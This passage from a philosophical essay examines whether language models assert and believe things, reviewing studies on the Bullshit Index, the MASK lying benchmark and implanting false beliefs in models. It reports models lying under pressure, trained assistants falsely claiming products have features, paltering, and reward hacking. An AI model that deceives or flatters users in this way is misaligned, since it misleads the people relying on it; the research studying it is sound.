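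- A car dealer says that a car has never been in a crash, although he knows it has.
- A press officer announces that her company's new toy is safe. The engineers have tested it and it is safe, but she has never formed an opinion.
- The retired psychiatrist with a damaged memory filter says that she has patients to see today.
- A dinner guest makes a claim about medieval trade to sound learned. He neither knows nor cares whether it is true, but it happens to be.

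The guest is what the philosopher Harry Frankfurt calls a bullshitter. In a passage quoted in Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit*, Frankfurt explains that a bullshitter, unlike a liar, need not misrepresent the facts or his beliefs about them, but must misrepresent what he is up to. The guest appears to be passing on information but is trying to impress.

| Speaker | Must know it | Must be true | Must be reasonable to believe | Must believe it |
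|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creationist teacher | Broken | Kept | Kept | Broken |
| Lying car dealer | Broken | Broken | Broken | Broken |
| Press officer | Broken | Kept | Kept, if she has reason to trust the engineers | Broken |
| Confabulating psychiatrist | Broken | Broken | Disputable | Kept |
| Bullshitting guest | Broken | Kept | Broken | Broken |

On this view, all five make assertions, whichever rule is correct. Some can satisfy a rule without tracking the truth. The guest satisfies the truth rule by luck, and the psychiatrist satisfies the belief rule because the mechanism that should have corrected her has failed. Stella's assertions to her pupils are better regulated for truth than her beliefs, because only her assertions respond to the evidence.

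The other accounts differ mainly on the press officer and the guest. The press officer wants journalists to believe that the toy is safe, which is enough for Grice. But Bach and Robert Harnish held that an asserter also intends her words to be a reason to think she believes the claim, and the press officer may not intend that. On a commitment account, the company is naturally seen as making the assertion through her, since it will have to answer for the claim. The guest asserts his claim on Searle's account, but perhaps not on Grice's if he wants only admiration and doesn't care whether anyone believes him. Peirce allowed that a speaker with a sufficient excuse escapes the penalty for a false assertion, and in the psychiatrist's case the brain injury is presumably such an excuse.

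### How much confidence an assertion needs

Mandelkern and Dorst (2021), in *Assertion is Weak*, argue that even Williamson's critics usually ask too much of speakers. In one of their examples, John is bringing takeaway to dinner. Liam thinks there is a 55 percent chance it will be Indian, 25 percent Chinese, 15 percent Thai and 5 percent Italian. When someone asks what John will bring, Liam says, "He'll bring Indian." This answer seems fine, although "He'll bring Chinese" would be strange.

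The probability can be lower still. If Claire holds 500 of the 2,000 tickets in an office lottery and 1,500 colleagues hold one each, someone asked who will win can naturally answer "It'll be Claire", although her chance is only one in four. Similarly, a host with 98 acceptances may say that 98 guests are coming. If each guest independently has a 1 percent chance of staying away, the probability that all 98 come is about 37 percent (0.99⁹⁸).

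An obvious reply is that these are predictions or guesses, not assertions. Mandelkern and Dorst accept either label, but they ask for a way to distinguish guesses from assertions that does not simply define assertions as the utterances with strict rules. They also find that guesses and assertions share features. "It'll be Claire, but I don't know that it'll be Claire" sounds wrong even as a prediction, and people should generally say only what they think is true, whether they are guessing or asserting.

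Mandelkern and Dorst's own rule is to say what you believe, though they hold that belief can be weak. On their view, assertion and belief both involve a trade-off between being accurate and being informative. "He'll bring some kind of food" is almost certain to be true, but it is useless as an answer. They therefore greatly reduce how much evidence a speaker needs but still require belief, so Stella's lesson remains a problem for them. On their view, someone answering a question would only need to rank the possible answers by probability and weigh that against how much each would tell the listener, without a mark that records one answer as true.

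### Judging a claim and choosing to assert it

*Intuitive Theories of Truth* (Oktar, Handley-Miner and colleagues, 2026) separates three questions that people face about a statement: whether it is the kind of thing that could be true, whether it is true, and whether to assert it as true. Someone who thinks taste is subjective may stop at the first question when considering "Liquorice is delicious." Even after judging a statement true, a person may keep quiet because she has signed a confidentiality agreement.

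People can also assert things that are not strictly accurate for practical reasons. Someone might exaggerate the danger of a mildly poisonous mushroom by telling a tourist "These mushrooms kill" to keep him from eating it. Oktar and colleagues cite an experiment in which people knew exactly how accurate a statement was, yet judged it true or false depending on whether its source was trying to inform or deceive. They suggest that people may not want to endorse a misleading statement or lend credibility to a dishonest source.

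Their framework is a research programme, and they don't claim that people work through the questions in order. But it reveals an ambiguity in the brain-imaging studies of belief. A volunteer who presses a button marked "true" has both judged a statement and reported that judgement to the researchers, so some of the measured activity may come from deciding what to report.

### Whether a chatbot can assert anything

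If assertion does not require belief, proving that a language model has no beliefs would not prove that it makes no assertions. Philosophers who deny that chatbots make assertions have therefore looked for something else that chatbots lack.

Butlin and Viebahn (2025), in *AI assertion*, set two requirements for assertion. A system's outputs must have the function of describing how things are, and the people who deal with the system must be able to sanction it. They base the second requirement on the idea that assertion is a social practice governed by norms. A language model that has only been pre-trained fails the first requirement. Fine-tuning for correctness, or for "groundedness", may give its outputs a descriptive function, but they conclude that a model fine-tuned in this way still fails the second.

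Butlin and Viebahn's descriptive requirement is easy to meet without belief, since even a fuel gauge has the function of describing something. Their sanctions requirement is more controversial. Developers do adjust models in response to wrong answers, but they do so during training, and a user whom the model has misled takes no part in it. A more serious difficulty is that someone who posts one anonymous message and never returns has surely asserted something, even though nobody can sanction them. Butlin and Viebahn could answer that this person is still the kind of being that others can hold to account. But that would make it harder to deny that a future AI agent makes assertions if it remembers its false reports and loses privileges because of them.

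Butlin and Viebahn also consider proxy assertion, in which a person uses an AI system to make an assertion on their behalf, much as a company uses a press officer. A human being would then be making the assertion through the chatbot. *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* objects that the commitments and entitlements of speech hold between particular speakers. Suppose an airline's chatbot tells a traveller that her fare is refundable. The airline can pay her, but if she asks why the fare is refundable, she won't find an employee who made the claim or had grounds for it.

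Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, propose a middle position. They reject both the appeal to proxies and fictionalism, roughly the view that people only pretend that chatbots assert things. Drawing on how assertion develops in children, they introduce a category of proto-assertion and place chatbot output in it. This avoids forcing a yes-or-no answer on a borderline case, but the comparison with children may be misleading. Adults correct a toddler who says "Doggy gone" and gradually expect her to give reasons, so her early statements are a stage in learning to assert. A deployed chatbot may never develop this way, and without that development, calling its output "proto-assertion" leaves unclear which missing features matter.

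Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, denies that present models can assert at all. His argument runs as follows:

1. A cooperative speaker must have "discursive respect", a disposition to give proper weight to the other person's goals in the conversation and to act accordingly.
2. Present language models are incapable of discursive respect, so they cannot be cooperative speakers.
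3. Asserting requires the ability to pass on knowledge in the way that fully successful human assertions do.
4. That ability requires the ability to be a cooperative speaker.
5. Present language models therefore cannot make assertions.

On this argument, liars can still make assertions, because they are able to cooperate even when they choose not to. Almotahari also responds to people who claim only that models make "quasi-assertions". They might point out that passengers learn about a delay from a loudspeaker in the same way whether a person or a computer makes the announcement. He answers that if quasi-assertion depends on cooperation, models are incapable of it too. If it doesn't, it passes on knowledge in a fundamentally different way from assertion. He suggests that a model may be more like a reliable clock, which people can learn from even though it doesn't assert anything.

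Almotahari's case against models rests on reciprocity. He argues that in a joint activity that depends on cooperation, anyone who shows respect is owed respect in return. Nobody owes a language model respect, so it cannot have shown any. This argument is vulnerable because he defines respect as a disposition, and a model that works out what a user wants to know and shapes its answer accordingly appears to have something close to that disposition. One could accept this and conclude instead that those who show such respect are not always owed it in return. To resist that conclusion, Almotahari needs to show that "deliberating" about someone's goals involves more than what a model does, which would return the dispute to whether models have mental states.

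A pluralist would deny that whether chatbots assert is a single question. As Marsili notes in *The definition of assertion*, on an influential view asserting a claim involves some kind of commitment to its truth, and philosophers have understood this commitment in different ways. When a user challenges a claim, a chatbot can often give reasons, cite a source, or withdraw the claim, as Brandom and MacFarlane expect of an asserter. But it does not accept blame as Alston's asserter does. A pluralist can therefore say that it asserts in one sense and not in the other. This answer fits the variety of accounts, but it may seem incomplete. Someone deciding whether to rely on a chatbot's medical advice needs to know which kind of commitment entitles her to trust a speaker, and distinguishing two senses of "assert" does not tell her.

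### The charge of bullshit

Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater argued in 2024 that ChatGPT's falsehoods are neither lies nor hallucinations. A speaker must have some concern with how things are to lie or misperceive, whereas developers design language models to produce convincing text. They therefore call the output bullshit, even when it happens to be true. According to *Is ChatGPT Really Bullshit?*, they distinguish "soft" bullshit, which requires only indifference to truth, from "hard" bullshit, which also requires an intention to deceive people about what the speaker is doing. They are confident that ChatGPT produces soft bullshit but consider hard bullshit a more controversial possibility, because it would require the system to have intentions.

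*Is ChatGPT Really Bullshit?* objects to applying Frankfurt's category, which it describes as partly moral, to a language model. The dinner guest deserves criticism because he could have cared about medieval trade and chose not to. A wall clock has no concern for the truth either, but nobody calls its readings bullshit. If soft bullshit requires only a lack of concern for the truth, the clock produces it too. If it requires failing to care when one could have, Hicks and his colleagues must first show that a model is capable of caring.

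Their appeal to design also faces Levinstein and Herrmann's objection about goals and means, since a model built to produce convincing text may use the facts to do so. Carl Bergstrom and Brandon Ogbunu avoid this objection by defining a model's bullshit in terms of its designers' intentions and denying that the model has any beliefs, so their charge is about the designers rather than the model.

### An index of indifference

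Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, turned indifference to truth into something researchers can measure. They ask a model a multiple-choice question about a statement and take the probability p it gives to "true" as its internal belief. They then record what it claims in conversation, with y = 1 if it claims that the statement is true and y = 0 if it claims that it is false. The Bullshit Index is

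BI = 1 − |r|, where r = ((μ₁ − μ₀) / σ) · √(q(1 − q)).

Here μ₁ is the average p for the statements the model claims are true, μ₀ is the average for those it claims are false, σ is the standard deviation of p, and q is the share of statements it claims are true. The number r is the correlation between belief and claim.

Suppose a speaker gives statements A and B a probability of 0.9 and statements C and D a probability of 0.1, so that σ is 0.4.

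| Speaker | Claims are true | r | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest speaker | A and B | 1 | 0 |
| Liar who reverses everything | C and D | −1 | 0 |
| Speaker who tosses a coin | A and C | 0 | 1 |
| Speaker who likes to say yes | A, B and C | 0.58 | 0.42 |

The liar scores 0 because he has to follow the truth closely to avoid it. But few liars reverse everything. A calculating liar who told the truth about A and D and lied about B and C would score 1, like the coin-tosser, even though he considered whether each statement was true. A high index therefore shows that a speaker's claims correlate weakly, if at all, with his beliefs, but it doesn't show that he is indifferent to the truth.

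Liang and colleagues used the index to study reinforcement learning from human feedback in two small models, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. The training, which rewarded immediate user satisfaction, raised the index by 0.285 (95 percent confidence interval 0.216 to 0.355). In one test, the models acted as shopping assistants for a customer who wanted a certain feature. The models had private information about whether the cheapest product had it. The table shows how often Llama 3 8B claimed that the product had the feature.

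| The assistant's information | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| The product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Nothing about the feature | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The multiple-choice answers deteriorated less. Liang and colleagues conclude that the training made the model less committed to reporting the truth rather than more confused about it. The model still claimed the feature less often when the product lacked it, so it was not wholly indifferent to the truth. Its behaviour resembles that of the speaker who likes to say yes.

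These results count against the idea that every language model is equally indifferent to truth. Before this training, the assistant's claims reflected the information it had fairly well, and a different reward might have preserved or strengthened that connection. Hicks and his colleagues could reply that reflecting information is not the same as caring about it. That is a fair point about the word "bullshit", but they would be conceding that a model's statements can depend on what it has found out.

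Training also nearly doubled the estimated harm that paltering did to shoppers' decisions. Paltering means using true statements to create a false impression, for instance by praising an investment fund's past returns without mentioning its high risks. A palterer can follow every rule in the table of five speakers, since she may know, believe and have good evidence for each thing she says.

### What models say under pressure

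The MASK benchmark tests for lies. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, define lying as stating something that differs from one's belief with the intention that someone accept it as true. Their 1,500 test cases each concern a fact that the researchers can check. For each case, they follow three steps:

1. They give the model a prompt that creates pressure to misstate the fact, such as a request for a favourable press statement.
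2. They ask about the same fact neutrally three times and, for yes-or-no facts, add two indirect questions. If the answers agree, they count them as the model's belief.
3. Another language model extracts the position taken in each response, and a program compares the position under pressure with the belief.

Honesty is separate from accuracy. A model that always says the Great Wall is visible from the Moon is inaccurate but honest, while one that says so only when writing for a tourist board is lying.

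Among ten models from early 2025 or before, the share of cases in which the model lied ranged from 26.6 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0 percent for Grok 2. Across 27 models, those trained with more computation were more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but tended to be less honest (−0.60). Ren and colleagues' honesty score counts everything that isn't a lie, including the many cases where a model avoids committing itself. Claude 3.7 Sonnet therefore scores 73.4 percent, although no model they show was explicitly honest in more than 46 percent of cases.

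Newer measurements vary widely. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b an honesty score of 88.3 percent, while Code World Model and most of the other models tested scored around 45 percent. The report describes its score as the proportion of honest responses, so these figures may not be comparable with those from 2025. They do show that a high score is achievable and that not every model released since the original study reaches one.

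Whether the tests reveal lying depends partly on whose assertion the output is. A model that drafts a misleading press statement on request is more like the press officer or her speechwriter than the car dealer. Ren and colleagues address this by taking GPT-4o out of its role afterwards and asking whether its earlier response was honest. Its answers matched the benchmark's verdict in 83.6 percent of cases. The model could usually identify the mismatch, but this does not establish that it lied, because a novelist could also report that her narrator's statements were false without having lied.

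MASK is also limited in what it can show about belief, because it infers a model's belief from its neutral answers and so compares what the model says in one setting with what it says in another. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) goes further by changing the activations of Llama 3.3 70B. Shifting them in a direction associated with honesty raised the share of MASK cases with honest answers from 53.6 percent to as much as 81.2 percent. The improvement was greatest for facts the model already knew or found in the prompt, and smaller for statistics. The model's activations therefore affect whether its statements under pressure match its neutral answers, but the shift might work by making the model abandon the role in the prompt, without changing how it represents truth.

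## Whether the parallel between brains and language models holds

A test for lying, such as MASK, makes sense only if models have beliefs that their statements can contradict. Critics who think that a believer needs a mechanism for truth deny this, and the parity argument is the quickest reply to them. Written out in full, it runs as follows:

1. People believe things.
2. People have no mechanism for tracking the truth.
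3. So believing things does not require a mechanism for tracking the truth.
4. So the lack of such a mechanism does not stop language models from believing things.

The argument is valid as long as "mechanism for tracking the truth" means the same thing throughout. Hardly anyone denies the first premise, so the main question is whether the second is true. Its defenders usually argue that nobody has found such a mechanism in the brain, which is a weaker claim than that none exists.

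### One argument, four meanings

If a truth-tracking mechanism is whatever makes people's beliefs vary with the facts, the second premise is false. People who look out of the window usually form different beliefs when it is raining and when it is dry, because of how their eyes and brains work.

The parallel holds better for a dedicated truth tag, because brain research has not established that people have one and the main theories of belief do not require one. A critic who denied that models have beliefs only because nobody had found such a tag in them would have to explain why the same gap does not matter in people. But the critic could instead require only that a system treat claims it believes differently from claims it merely supposes. People do this. For example, they don't set out for a shop that they have only imagined to be open.

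If the mechanism that belief requires is regulation for truth, the second premise is again false, because people look twice, ask others and notice when a claim conflicts with what they know. The case of the psychiatrist who tried to leave her therapy sessions shows that a belief can survive when one of these checks fails, but it doesn't show that people manage without any.

Adults also have the concept of truth, so a defender of the argument could replace "people" with "three-year-olds", who seem to have beliefs although most of them fail false-belief tasks. This version works against a critic who says belief requires a full understanding of false belief, but not against one who thinks a talking three-year-old already partly grasps the difference between what she thinks and what is true.

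| Meaning of "mechanism" | Do people have it? | Does the argument excuse models that lack it? |
|---|---|---|
| Covariation | Yes, for familiar matters | No |
| Dedicated truth tag | Not established | Yes, unless researchers find one in people |
| Regulation for truth | Yes, imperfectly | No |
| Concept of truth | Adults do | Only if young children or animals replace "people" |

The argument often seems stronger than this because the meaning of "truth-tracking mechanism" changes halfway through. Birds take off without engines, if an "engine" is a machine that burns fuel, but it does not follow that anything could take off without a source of power. Similarly, researchers have not found a truth tag in the brain, which makes the second premise plausible, but the critic's complaint may be that models cannot check what they say. Shanahan makes this kind of complaint with his central example of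 the person who walks over and looks into the pot.

Even where the argument succeeds, it only removes an objection to the claim that models have beliefs. A stone has no truth tag either, and the argument correctly implies that this isn't why a stone has no beliefs. Showing that models have beliefs requires evidence about models, and critics have proposed several ways models might differ from people.

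### Correction by the world

Someone who wrongly believes that the milk is fresh finds out when she tastes it. A language model cannot be corrected this way during pre-training, because it learns about the world only from text that people wrote.

People, too, depend on others for some of their beliefs. Most people who accept Fermat's Last Theorem have never read the proof, and many who know that Canberra is the capital of Australia have never been there. So the world need not correct each belief directly. A critic can more reasonably require that the world correct some of a believer's beliefs directly, and that the believer have some way of judging what others say.

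Training on tasks with checkable answers provides some direct correction. Suppose a model treats a sorting function as returning a new list when the function actually rearranges the old one. Programs that rely on this mistake will fail their tests, regardless of what people have written about the function, and training will make the model less likely to write them. But this works only where a computer can check the answer, as in programming and mathematics. No automatic test can establish what a witness saw. A model may also learn to exploit a flaw in the test instead of solving the problem, which researchers call reward hacking.

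A model working as an agent can correct itself during a task. It runs a program, reads an error message, finds that a function has a new name and uses that name from then on. This is regulation for truth by Shah and Velleman's standard, and an encyclopedia can't do it. However, the model's parameters stay the same, so it will start its next task with the old name unless developers have given it somewhere to keep notes.

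Longer reasoning does not replace checking claims against the world. Slocum and colleagues implanted false claims in Qwen3-32B, a model trained to reason before it answers, and prompted it to consider critically whether its knowledge was reliable. Up to about 1,200 tokens of extra reasoning made almost no difference. In one case, the model wrote that people commonly advise baking cakes at 350°F but still settled on the implanted 450°F. Slocum and colleagues suspect that current reasoning training does not reward models for questioning what they firmly hold. The experiment tested only reflection, because the model had no way to check the claims against the world, for example by baking a cake.

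*Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues, 2026) also offers some evidence on how models weigh what others tell them. The researchers asked Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B questions they could normally answer, such as who manufactured the Infiniti QX. The answer is Nissan, but some prompts claimed it was Fiat. The researchers copied the model's activations at many points in its reasoning and inserted them into a separate run of the same model, in place of the "x" in "Sure, I'll tell you about x". They then noted whether the model went on to mention Nissan or Fiat.

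Their score is the share of points that yielded the true answer minus the share that yielded the false one. If 60 percent of the points yielded "Nissan" and 25 percent yielded "Fiat", the score would be 0.35.

| What the prompt added to the question | Gemma (median score) | Llama (median score) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| The false answer, in an irrelevant sentence | 0.34 | 0.49 |
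| The false claim, from an unreliable source | −0.22 | 0.27 |
| The false claim, from a reliable source | −0.40 | 0.20 |
| The false claim, with no source | −0.35 | 0.21 |

Both models gave more weight to an encyclopedia than to an anonymous Reddit post, as a sensible reader would. But the source mattered much less than the claim itself, and a claim with no source had almost as much effect as one from an encyclopedia. The models therefore adjust their answers to the quality of the evidence, though only weakly in this test. The score is also limited because it measures how easily the researchers could decode the word "Fiat" from the activations, and a model that was considering Fiat in order to reject it would have a lower score too.

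### Stability across contexts

A woman who believes that Canberra is the capital of Australia still believes it when she changes the subject or says otherwise as an actress in a play. So when a language model affirms a claim as an assistant and denies it as a character in a story, this is weak evidence that it lacks a belief. A more informative test is whether the model keeps to the claim under pressure when nobody has asked it to play a part.

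Slocum and colleagues compared three ways of giving a model a false claim:

- They wrote 20 persuasive instructions for the model's prompt and used the most effective one.
- They edited the parameters associated with the claim.
- They trained the model on thousands of documents that treated the claim as fact.

Models given the claim in their prompt used it in practical tasks and in estimates several steps removed from it, but often gave it up when another model argued against it. Editing the parameters sometimes implanted the claim or one of its consequences, but not a coherent view. Only training on documents produced claims that usually lasted. Models trained this way mostly maintained them even when the researchers told the models they had just been trained on something false and should answer from first principles.

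An ordinary truth probe did not reveal this difference. It usually classified the false claim as true and the original fact as false, both in models that had only read the claim in a prompt and in models trained on documents. The probe therefore gave much the same result for claims that models defended and claims that they soon abandoned. This is the problem that Friedman and Duede anticipated, since a model that adopts a claim because of an instruction in the prompt is closer to accepting the claim than to believing it.

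A stricter probe, trained to separate implanted falsehoods from true statements, detected most of the implanted claims but missed the most plausible ones, which were about recent events. Detecting a claim did not prove that the model disbelieved it. The invented documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do, and the probe may have picked up on a trace of that.

Some implanted claims led to different behaviour in different settings. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used the law to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to find errors in a text. This is a good reason to deny that the model simply believed the law. But it does not clearly distinguish the model from people, because the man with Capgras delusion admitted that he would hardly have believed his story if someone else had told it.

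Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, tried to make a claim in the prompt work like one that a model had learned. They trained Qwen3-8B on documents about thousands of false claims, each document preceded by its claim inside a special tag, and then put new false claims in the tag. They counted a response as belief only if the model acted on the claim and didn't name the prompt as its source in either its answer or its written reasoning. On simple questions, the rate of belief rose from 9 percent in the original model to 65 percent after training on 100 claims and 86 percent after 10,000.

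Sutradhar and Roger also translated activations from the middle of the model into words. When the tag contained a false claim, words such as "false" and "wrong" appeared in the original model but hardly ever in the trained one. However, the trained model gave up its claims when challenged more often than models trained on a single claim did. An extra round of training, which rewarded the model for not mentioning the tag, raised its scores on several tests. Sutradhar and Roger acknowledge that these scores are harder to trust because the extra round trained the model on what the tests measured.

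Whoever writes the tag can replace one of these apparent beliefs by editing a line of text. Nozick's man in the tank has beliefs even though he depends on his operators in much the same way, so outside control is compatible with belief. But a claim that disappears with its tag lacks the persistence of a standing belief, and at best resembles an occurrent one.

Even a claim implanted by training may have less influence than researchers hope. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) describes an attempt to implant a belief about reward hacking in a model before training that rewarded reward hacking. The belief did not prevent that training from causing broader misalignment. The model may still have held the belief, since a belief need not control how later training changes a model's parameters.

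### Monitoring one's own beliefs

People can notice that they are unsure and decide to look something up, though they don't notice every mistake. Most theories don't require a believer to monitor its beliefs, so a failure to monitor them would matter mainly to someone who, like Davidson, thinks belief requires the concept of belief.

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports experiments in which models could decline to answer. In one, the researchers told models to decline whenever their confidence fell below a given level, and varied that level. They report causal evidence about both the internal signals of confidence and the rule a model uses to turn them into a decision to answer or decline. If a model declines because an internal signal is low, it is using information about its own state, not merely reproducing cautious phrases from its training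 text.

Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues tested whether models can report such states. They divided their measurements of how strongly an answer was present into low, medium and high, labelled 1, 2 and 3. They showed a model 30 labelled questions without explaining the labels, then asked it to label new questions. Guessing would be right a third of the time. Gemma was right 39 to 48 percent of the time. Llama was right 46 to 54 percent of the time on factual questions, but only 34 to 35 percent on questions about what a pronoun referred to.

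The models might have learned which kinds of question tend to have which label, without monitoring anything. To rule this out, the researchers inserted activations representing the false answer without changing the question's text. On factual questions, Gemma then gave the false answer the "high" label 47 percent of the time, up from 17 percent, so its reports depended on something besides the text. But inserting these activations may have much the same effect as mentioning the false answer in the prompt, in which case Gemma could have been responding to new content rather than observing the strength of its own belief.

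Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues use the word "belief" for the representation of a possible answer, such as Paris, rather than a representation that Paris is the capital of France. They showed that these representations affect what the model does. When they strengthened the answer that a model had not chosen, the balance between the two answers shifted in the intended direction in 66.7 to 85.4 percent of cases, against the 50 percent expected by chance. But a shift in the balance does not always change the answer, and a state can make a model more likely to say "Paris" without being a belief about anything.

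### Separating the facts from what someone believes

If a user says "I believe that the sun goes round the earth" and asks whether she believes it, the right answer is yes. Suzgun, Gur and colleagues (2024), in *Belief in the Machine*, tested whether models can distinguish such questions from questions about the facts. According to Nature Asia's *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025), the published version of the research covered 24 models and 13,000 questions, and models released from May 2024 onwards were on average 34.3 percent less likely to acknowledge a user's false belief than a true one. The models corrected the false belief instead of confirming that the user held it.

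The same models had little difficulty with other people's false beliefs. When the question was about what Mary believed, their accuracy fell by only 1.6 percent if the belief was false, compared with 15.5 percent for older models. A model with no concept of false belief should have failed these questions too, so the lack of that concept probably doesn't explain the earlier failure.

Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*, found a simpler explanation, which is that the models may be answering whether a claim is true instead of whether the user believes it. They asked ten open models, including Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5, questions of the form "I believe that X. Do I believe that X?" and varied the verb. With "believe", accuracy was 28 percentage points lower for false claims than for true ones. The gap grew to 50 points with "vaguely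 remember", but with "seriously doubt" accuracy was 14 points higher for false claims. The reversal fits this explanation because a model judging whether X is true would be more likely to confirm a doubt about X when X is false.

Nguyen and Salim then told the models whether to check the facts. The table shows how often the models correctly confirmed the user's attitude to a false claim.

| Phrase in the question | No instruction | Must check the facts | Must not check the facts |
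|---|---|---|---|
| "Believe", "think", "suppose", "am certain" (average) | 48.3% | 37.2% | 80.7% |
| "Vaguely remember" | 33.4% | 25.0% | 62.0% |
| "Seriously doubt" | 69.1% | 61.2% | 80.6% |

Adding one sentence of instruction removed most of the errors, so the models could usually do the task but had been doing a different one. Evidence from their attention supported the same conclusion. In Llama 3.1 8B, reducing attention to the claim raised accuracy on false beliefs from 59 to 71 percent and hardly affected the model's ability to classify the claim itself as true or false. Reducing attention had a clear effect in only one of the ten models. Nguyen and Salim did not test the leading closed models.

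The mistake also counts against critics' view that models cannot distinguish truth from falsehood. The models went wrong because their answers depended on whether the claim was true, or at least on whether it agreed with what they had learned. Many people would also misread the question, since people rarely ask to be told what they have just said they believe.

Other evidence suggests that models have some grasp of belief, but an inconsistent one. Steele and colleagues cite a study of 41 open models in which larger models were more sensitive to what a character in a story would know. Zheng and colleagues, who studied Moore's paradox, found less consistency. They described a speaker who has good evidence for a claim but does not believe it, like someone who has read an inspection report showing that a glass skywalk is safe but still expects the glass to give way. When asked what this speaker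 could say, the models had her deny the claim. But when asked who might say "The skywalk is safe, but I do not believe it", they included the same speaker. Letting the models reason first made such mismatches between their answers more frequent.

A person who understands belief should be able to use that understanding in both speaking and listening. The models seem instead to have learned several partly separate skills, which is evidence against their having a unified concept of belief. However, only a demanding theory would require such a concept for having beliefs.

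### Whether models represent propositions at all

Mácha thinks that people and models differ in something more basic than these abilities. He distinguishes two problems. The truth source problem is that nobody has reliably marked the true statements in a model's training text, its prompts or the web pages it finds. The truth representation problem is that a model represents the meanings of tokens, but only propositions can be true or false. In his view, better sources would not solve the second problem, so a model that searches the web before answering still doesn't represent anything that can be true or false.

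Mácha supports this with the side effects of editing models. When researchers corrected one model's answer about the capital of Namibia, the model became less likely to name Moscow as the capital of Russia. He infers that models have no proper place to store a fact, and proposes that future models give each basic proposition its own vector, so that one can change without disturbing the others.

The parity argument is useful here because nobody has found that the brain has a separate vector, or anything like one, for each proposition. If people can believe things without such an arrangement, its absence does not stop models from believing them. The Namibia case, like the small network that Ramsey, Stich and Garon built, may show that a model's beliefs would not be separate items, but some philosophers deny that beliefs have to be separate. Mácha accepts that current models represent basic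 propositions, spread over a very large number of vectors. He therefore objects to the form of the representation, and he needs a further argument that this form cannot support belief.

Mácha also argues that models produce so many falsehoods that Davidson's interpreter could not reasonably assume that most of their beliefs are true. But the philosopher David Chalmers, whom Mácha is answering, points out that people give many wrong answers too, and that AI systems are consistently right on many subjects, which suggests that they have true beliefs about those subjects.

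The evidence supports Chalmers. In Suzgun and colleagues' published results, the newer models correctly judged 91.1 percent of true statements and 91.5 percent of false ones. An interpreter can still attribute beliefs at that rate of error. Models do worse on obscure subjects, where they may invent a book or a court case, and the interpreter may have no stable belief to attribute. But this would limit what a model believes without ruling out belief altogether, just as a person who makes things up about medieval trade can still know where she lives.
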